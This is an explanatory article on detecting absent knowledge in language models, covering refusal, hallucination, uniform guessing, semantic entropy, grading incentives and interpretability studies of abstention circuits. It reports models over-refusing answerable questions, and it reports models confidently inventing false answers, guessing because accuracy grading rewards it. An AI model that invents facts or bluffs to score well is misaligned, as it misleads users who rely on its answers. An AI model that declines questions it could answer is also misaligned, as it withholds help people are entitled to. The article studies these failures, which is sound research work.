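# How to detect absent knowledge in language models: refusal, hallucination and uniform guessing

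## What does it mean for a language model not to know something?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing, and its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, store many facts as a result. No model stores every fact. A model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question may decline to answer, state something false, or, on a multiple-choice test, spread its probability evenly over the options. Detecting absent knowledge means inferring from such behaviour whether the model stores the fact. This inference is uncertain, partly because researchers use several tests for whether a model stores a fact.

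### From tokens to answers

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

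Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The software divides every score by T before applying the softmax, so a token with probability p at T = 1 ends up with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

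Temperature changes a model's outputs but not its parameters. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that on questions models had already answered correctly, accuracy over ten trials per question fell steadily as the temperature rose. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature always increases the uncertainty of a single choice among fixed options, without changing the most likely option. This guarantee does not extend to whole sequences of tokens, so a higher temperature may not make full answers more varied.

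Different strings can carry the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A model assigns probabilities to strings, but a question about knowledge concerns the answer, so researchers want the total probability of all the strings that mean the same thing. Because nobody can list every such string, they sample many replies, have a second language model sort them by meaning, and count the replies in each group. This gives an estimate of the response distribution, the probabilities a model gives to its possible responses to a prompt.

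Multiple-choice questions make it easier to measure the probability a model gives each answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options with letters and read off the probability of each letter. Because a single token represents each option, an answer's probability is no longer split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

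How closely agreement among a model's samples matches its accuracy also depends on the stage of training. A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, has learned only to predict what comes next in a document. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, developers then post-train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence: if 70% of the samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-training with reinforcement learning disrupted this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. Agreement among an assistant's samples is therefore a clue to its accuracy, but 70% agreement does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right.

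### Measuring spread

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is −Σ p ln p, and the unit is the nat. One certain answer gives 0, and four equally probable options give ln 4, about 1.386 nats. The maximum grows with the number of options, so comparing questions with different numbers of options requires normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by that maximum. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.94 / 1.386 = 0.68. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes semantic entropy, which is the same quantity computed over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing.

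To judge whether a score such as entropy picks out wrong answers, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of only the first token of each answer in 16 open models. It separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, which makes it informative on average but weak evidence about any one answer.

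### Where researchers set the bar for knowing

Kadavath and colleagues measured how well a model knows an answer by the share of its samples at temperature 1 that are correct. A model that gives the right birthplace in 13 of 20 samples scores 0.65.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) divided the scale into four categories. They put each question to a version of Google's PaLM 2 under ten different prompts, collecting one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 for each prompt. A fact was HighlyKnown if all ten greedy answers were correct and MaybeKnown if only some were. It was WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer was correct but at least one sampled answer was, and Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. These categories made up 24%, 23%, 17% and 36% of their dataset, respectively. When asked for the capital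 of Toledo District, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, so the fact was MaybeKnown.

The Unknown label is not fully reliable, because a run of failures only limits how probable the right answer can be. A model that gives the right answer in 1% of samples would still miss it in all of 160 independent samples about 20% of the time. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes experiments that keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Dropping the middle of the scale makes the contrast cleaner but does not remove this problem.

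*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It tests each fact with four questions, two phrasings in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times, and it counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its gradable responses to every question are correct. A model that answers perfectly in one direction but fails in the other does not know the fact by this test, though Gekhman and colleagues might have classified the fact as HighlyKnown.

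A lenient standard counts a fact as accessible if the model gets it right under any equivalent prompt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to questions that models had answered wrongly, trying 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, none of which added hints. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as the full 30. But because one correct answer is enough, lucky guesses can also pass. Among the questions that passed, the median rate of correct answers over the paraphrases was only 17% for one model and 13% for another. Four or five correct answers in 30 would be good evidence that a model has stored a clockmaker's birthplace, which could be any of hundreds of towns, but no evidence that it has stored the answer to a yes-or-no question.

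### Absent, unexpressed and unanswerable

A model can fail every one of these tests and still have the fact stored. To check for stored facts, Calderon and colleagues gave models the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked them to complete it or answer a question about it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 reproduced 95–98% of the facts this way, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed the stricter knowledge test on roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Letting such models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. Facts on Wikipedia tend to be prominent, so the share stored could be much lower for obscure material.

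Sok and colleagues gave models less help, supplying only the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from starting the reply. Because the correct first token gives away part of the answer, they call these errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model held the fact. The models could also correct most of these errors by reasoning, without being given the first token.

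*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A simple classifier was trained to score answers from the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

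One good prompt can reveal a fact that a thousand samples missed, so no number of failures proves that a model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues treat their count of unrecoverable errors as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since adding prompts can lower the count but never raise it. The same difficulty applies to tests of unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain information.

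Some questions cannot be answered because they rest on a false premise, leave out essential information, or ask about something nobody could know, such as what a clockmaker dreamed on a given night in 1760. The right response is to point this out, and doing so does not reveal a gap in the model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, accordingly has grading instructions that give credit for identifying a problem with the question as well as for "I don't know".

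### Names for the responses

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the query is unanswerable, the model lacks confidence, or the request conflicts with human values. Detecting absent knowledge requires separating the last kind, policy refusals, from abstentions in a narrower sense, where the model declines because it does not know the answer or the question cannot be answered. In a policy refusal, the model declines because the request is disallowed, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, a chatbot that will not give out a private person's home address may or may not have the address in its parameters.

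The meaning of "hallucination" is more disputed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any inaccurate modelling of the world that a user can observe, including a summary that contradicts its source. Kim and colleagues restrict it to confident errors, and found that only 35% of the papers in their audit defined it that way. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of fact. In this sense, a hallucination, or invention, is a specific false or unsupported claim presented as an answer.

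A varied hallucination is an invention that changes from one sample to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A repeated hallucination is an invention or false belief that the model gives in nearly every sample. The term "confabulation" is best avoided, because Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that vary with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every prompt.

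A model guesses uniformly when it gives each option about the same probability on a single question. This is easiest to see in a forced-choice test, where the model must pick one of the listed options.

### One question, twenty samples

Suppose a county history and a few web pages record that Tobias Wendlake, a fictional eighteenth-century clockmaker, was born in Ludlow. An experimenter asks a model for his birthplace 20 times at temperature 1. Eight replies read "Ludlow", seven "He was born in Ludlow", four "Ludlow, Shropshire" and one "Hereford". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.21 nats, which looks like considerable doubt. If replies with the same meaning are grouped, 19 say Ludlow and one says Hereford, and the entropy drops to 0.20 nats.

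The experimenter then offers four lettered options, in the order Ludlow, Hereford, Shrewsbury, Leominster, and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. The table compares this model with four others, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Behaviour | 20 free-form replies | Entropy over answers (nats) | Probabilities of the four options | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
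| Knows | Ludlow 19, Hereford 1 | 0.20 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Abstains | "I don't know" in various wordings, 20 | 0 | Abstentions do not settle it | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Invents a different town each time | 20 wrong towns, once each | 3.00 | For example 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Repeats one wrong town | Hereford 19, Ludlow 1 | 0.20 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Guesses evenly | No options to spread over; may abstain or invent | Varies | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

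The model that knows and the model that repeats Hereford have identical entropies in both formats. Entropy measures agreement among a model's answers, so distinguishing the two models requires checking the county history. The abstaining model has the lowest entropy, so an experimenter has to count abstentions separately before computing entropy. The value of 3.00 nats is ln 20, the highest entropy that 20 samples can give, even if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of towns.

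The rows describe behaviour in a given format, and one model can move between them as the format changes. A model that invents towns in free-form replies may correctly pick Ludlow from a list. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) documents a similar shift. Models chose "Unknown" on certain questions when the prompt included that option, but answered the same questions with about 66% accuracy when it was removed, where chance was 50%. If the models either knew the answer to each question or guessed at random, they knew about a third of the answers, and real ignorance is a plausible explanation for the other two thirds.

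## Why does a model that does not know sometimes abstain and sometimes invent?

Two models that lack the same knowledge can respond in opposite ways. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test that gave each of 57 models 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for an unknown species. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano answered "NA" for 99.5% of the names, while Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct did so for only 8% and classified the rest as if they were real.

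The two main lines of explanation concern the behavior that training and grading reward, and the computation inside a model just before it replies.

### Generating a valid text is harder than recognising one

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining leads models to invent claims even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof compares generating a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

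Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. In the judging task, half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The theorem is then:

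generating error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 appears in both kinds of mistake a judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge may also reject valid texts. If the rejected texts make up 10% of the training distribution, they make up 5% of the judging task. A well-calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% therefore falls on errors, which is again about twice the 5% judging error.

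For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half the judging task, so the judging error rate is 1/2 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

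A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, and so away from this solution, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's fit to the training text. The theorem is therefore a result about base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

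### Why facts seen once predict errors

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know one if it was in the training data. The share of birthdays that a model will get wrong therefore depends on how many it never saw. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. Their share of the sample approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday is missing from the data. A calibrated base model that gives dates for these people will almost always be wrong.

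The formal lower bound on the error rate is the once-seen share minus three terms: 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ, which measures miscalibration. With a once-seen share of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the bound is about 18% for 100 million training examples but only 8% for one million.

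The theorem uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing, so it holds for any learning algorithm, including one that memorises every birthday it sees. It does not imply that models get the once-seen facts themselves wrong.

The theorem also gives only a minimum, and it assumes that facts are independent of one another and that each can be stated in only one way. Missing data is one of several causes of invention, since models sometimes fail on material that appears often. Kalai and colleagues give the example of references to books and articles, which models are known for inventing even though such references tend to appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

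### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain wherever it would otherwise invent, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages this. Under accuracy grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a very poor guess beats abstaining. They compare this to a student who bluffs on an exam because blank answers earn nothing. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

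If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming a clockmaker's birthplace correctly. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 with no penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 1, and −0.6 with a penalty of 3, so it should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the last.

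A model can respond to a penalty only if the prompt states it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with a rule that errors carry no penalty.

| Model | Scoring rule in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
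|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors carry no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Errors carry no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtakes it when the rule is added. GPT-5-mini's non-answers then fall by about 62 percentage points while its correct answers rise by about 6, so roughly one in ten of the additional answers is right. Most of its abstentions were therefore on questions that it could not answer correctly when told to try.

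The main experiment used four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Without a stated rule, this check cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 0.49 to 0.42 in the case of GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty tested. (With no penalty there was no reason to abstain, so there the model used its two answers to pick the better one, which is a different procedure.)

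Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Without the check, however, they still abstained too little at penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

These experiments varied the prompts and the scoring, but not the training. They show that accuracy can rank the less reliable of two models higher, and that a prompt can switch the same model from abstaining to guessing. It seems plausible that developers end up with models that guess because of public leaderboards, but these experiments don't test that. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released a model that declined most of these questions without being instructed to.

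### Familiar names and unfamiliar ones

Incentives can explain why one model abstains more than another, but not why the same model abstains on one question and invents an answer to the next. To find the cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic in 2025 traced the links between its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The features for an assistant's turn directly activate a "can't answer the question" feature, so the model declines by default. Features for well-known entities, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress that feature and allow the model to answer. By artificially changing these features, the researchers could make the model answer as if it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the information.

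This mechanism can go wrong when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. In one traced case, the model was asked for a paper by a particular researcher and named a real paper by other people. Recognising the researcher's name appears to have switched off the default. The same could happen with a clockmaker whose name appears in many auction catalogues that never mention where he was born.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a small number of active features, to look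 for features that were active on one group but not the other.

The best features worked for all four entity types and were in the middle layers of the model. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's activity while it processed a question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the unknown-entity feature in the smallest chat model raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly on average. In one example, however, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The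 effects were weaker in two larger models.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some of them normally carry an entity's attributes to the point where the answer begins. Boosting the feature made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was well known. A false "unknown" signal could therefore make the model more likely to refuse and make a stored fact harder to retrieve.

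All of this concerns whether a model recognises an entity, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that entity. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best feature, measured before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. That is well above chance, but the feature would miss many invented answers.

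### The commit-abstain margin

The model must turn such signals into the first word of a reply. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this step in ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divide the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and all other tokens, which they treat as beginning an answer. They identify the abstaining tokens from the openings of real abstentions in replies to a separate set of unanswerable questions.

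The commit-abstain margin is the score of the highest-scoring answering token minus that of the highest-scoring abstaining token, measured before the model produces any text. If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question. Because scores are logarithmic, its top answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its top abstaining token.

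The questions came from three datasets: open questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. The sign of the margin matched the model's subsequent behavior in 97.6% of cases, so a single step of computation is enough to predict the decision in most cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a range of 0.64 to 0.91 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

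Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions were on the answering side of zero, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Shifting the cutoff alone would not solve this, because about a third of the answerable questions were also on the abstaining side.

### Finding the components behind the margin

Each attention head and MLP sublayer in a model adds its output to a running total, which determines the model's final scores. The margin can therefore be split into one contribution per component, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining.

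To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only the gates, in three steps:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued training while pushing every gate open.
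3. Starting from the same result again, they continued training while pushing every gate closed.

Most gates opened or closed as they were pressured to, which suggests that their components have little to do with the decision. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These two groups form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

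The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. In every model, the layers up to 60–70% of the way through contained more than twice as many of them, and the running totals became roughly equal only near the end. Accordingly, on unanswerable questions the margin moves towards answering until about 80% of the way through, whatever the model eventually does. It then drops sharply if the model is going to abstain. Otherwise it keeps rising until about 90%, and the drop that follows is too small to make the model abstain.

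Nguyen and colleagues describe the late components as a correction that often fails. The late contributions must be too weak, not just late, because a late contribution to a sum counts as much as an early one of the same size.

They tested the role of each group by amplifying it. Moderately amplifying the commitment-promoting components reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 21% but raised wrongful answers from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components instead reduced wrongful answers to 20% and raised wrongful abstentions to 42%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 10 nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components by even a factor of 1,000 fell well short of eliminating wrongful answers.

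Removing the abstention-promoting components mostly turned abstentions into answers, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components did the same, and more strongly. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, and it lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average. Besides pushing the model towards an answer, these components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, so "commitment-promoting" is a somewhat misleading name.

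The circuit holds more information than the model uses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components, and it made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. It cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13% and did better than semantic entropy on these questions. For every model tested, it also beat the margin on two datasets it had not trained on, so it probably learned more than what the unanswerable questions in a particular dataset look like.

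Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions and state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable ones. The 27% figure therefore does not estimate how often models invent facts they lack. A question about what a clockmaker dreamed one night may contain signs that nobody could answer it. The circuit might respond quite differently to a question about his birthplace, which looks the same whether or not the model has stored the town.

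### Is abstention a trained behaviour?

Both lines of internal evidence come mostly from post-trained models. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts to see whether it would learn to express ignorance without post-training.

One study measured a model's internal uncertainty by perplexity, which shows how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 30 tokens at each step. The average was 31.3 on 92 prompts about real historical events. It was 2.39 times higher for invented events and 4.24 times higher for real events with a fictional detail added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

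None of this showed in what the model wrote. When a prompt said that the envoy Zhang Qian had brought the art of flight back from India, the model continued that the emperor was greatly pleased. It expressed uncertainty in 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its replies to familiar ones, the opposite of what it should do. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training texts, where an official may say "This foolish minister does not know" out of politeness and then give a detailed answer. They treat the difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

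Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on seven English and Japanese models that, like the first, had no post-training. Invented history was harder to predict than real history for six of the eight models, but none expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions. They conclude that language modelling alone does not teach a model to say "I don't know", and that this requires explicit training such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings of the model's replies.

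The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. None of the eight models was trained to abstain, so it cannot compare models with and without that training. The largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Counting set phrases is also a crude way to detect doubt. Some of the perplexity gap may reflect unfamiliar wording, because a phrase from one of the real prompts appears 40 times in the training texts, while key phrases from two of the invented prompts never appear. Perplexity here also measures how poorly a model predicts a sentence written by a researcher, which is different from the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

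Other evidence gives fairly convincing support to a weaker version of the conclusion, that pretraining supplies a signal of unfamiliarity and later training connects it to abstention. Ferrando and colleagues found their entity features using autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Google had included examples that encourage refusals in the chat model's training. Pretraining is unlikely to make the connection by itself, because "I don't know" in a training text describes what the writer did not know, which has little to do with what the model has stored.

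However, the training need not involve human feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in words with reasonable accuracy. Post-training is also not always enough. The Llama model classified 92% of the made-up species even though it had been instruction-tuned and its prompt offered "NA" as an answer.

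## How does asking the same question many times expose an invention?

A model that has stored a clockmaker's birthplace should name the same town nearly every time it is asked. If it hasn't stored the birthplace and doesn't abstain, its probability is usually spread over several plausible towns, so repeated sampling produces different answers. Experimenters can therefore detect inventions even on questions whose answers they cannot check.

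Kadavath and colleagues tested the idea in 2022. They drew 200 samples for each question and estimated entropy from the probability of each complete reply, without grouping replies that meant the same thing. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, their largest model had lower average entropy on the questions it got right. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, entropy became less informative as the models grew, because the larger ones often wrote many different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

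Some of the variation between answers is only in wording, and grouping the answers by meaning can remove it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it in 2024. Grouping does not help with questions that have many right answers.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
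2. Put two replies in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities, −Σ p ln p.
5. Flag the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose an experimenter asks ten times where Tobias Wendlake was born. Four replies name Hereford, three Shrewsbury, two Leominster and one Ludlow. Taking each group's share of the replies as its probability p, the four values of −p ln p are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and their sum, the semantic entropy, is 1.280 nats. If all ten replies name the same town, the single group has probability 1 and the entropy is 0. If each reply names a different town, the entropy reaches its maximum for ten replies, ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

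The 2023 version of the formula took an unweighted average of −ln p over the groups. With the same shares, it would give 1.508 nats, because the single "Ludlow" answer would count as much as the four "Hereford" answers. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, so a stray reply affects the result less.

Step 2 requires the most judgement. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small model that classifies a pair of statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They attached the question to each reply, because a reply such as "Ludlow" is not a statement by itself. They checked the grouping against their own hand labels for 300 replies, and it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

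Two-way entailment can be too strict. "Born in Ludlow" entails "born in Shropshire", but not the reverse. Five replies of each kind would form two groups and score 0.69 nats, although none contradicts another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method flagged a correct answer as a likely invention.

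Other ways of grouping replies can cause different errors. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups replies with similar enough lists. This works across languages, but it could group "He was born in Ludlow" with "He was born in Hereford", since they differ by only one word.

Step 3 normally requires the model's token probabilities. Long replies have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability per token, though they say this correction has little theoretical justification. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the score is unreliable because slight changes to the model can shift these probabilities a good deal. When the probabilities are unavailable, counting the replies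 in each group, as in the Wendlake example, works about as well.

Entropy has no natural threshold for step 5. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, chose one by fixing the rate of false alarms. They scored questions that a model answers reliably and set the threshold so that 10% of them exceeded it. Semantic entropy then flagged 76–87% of the questions that the model did not answer reliably on TriviaQA, depending on the model, but only 51–57% on CoQA.

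Those figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the hallucination label partly measures the same thing as the score. A question counted as reliably answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples matched the reference answer. A model that was right in 12 of 20 samples therefore counted as hallucinating, and its samples were bound to disagree to some extent.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some of the questions normally come with a passage containing the answer, which they withheld so that the models would make more mistakes. They took a separate reply at temperature 0.1 as the model's answer, and GPT-4 compared it with the reference answer.

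Entropy calculated after grouping answers by meaning detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 without grouping. Two other methods scored about the same as ungrouped entropy. P(True), which shows the model its own samples and measures the probability it gives to an answer being true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687 and did worse on kinds of question it had not trained on.

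The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats in every sample, which this method cannot detect. The 0.790 is therefore a conservative estimate of how well semantic entropy detects hallucinations that vary between samples. It is also an average across models that are now several generations old.

Long answers need extra steps, because two accurate biographies of one person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. Averaging this entropy over the six questions detected wrong claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the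 claim was likely to be true. The method required 18 new answers per claim, or an average of nearly 130 per biography.

### Checking one statement at a time

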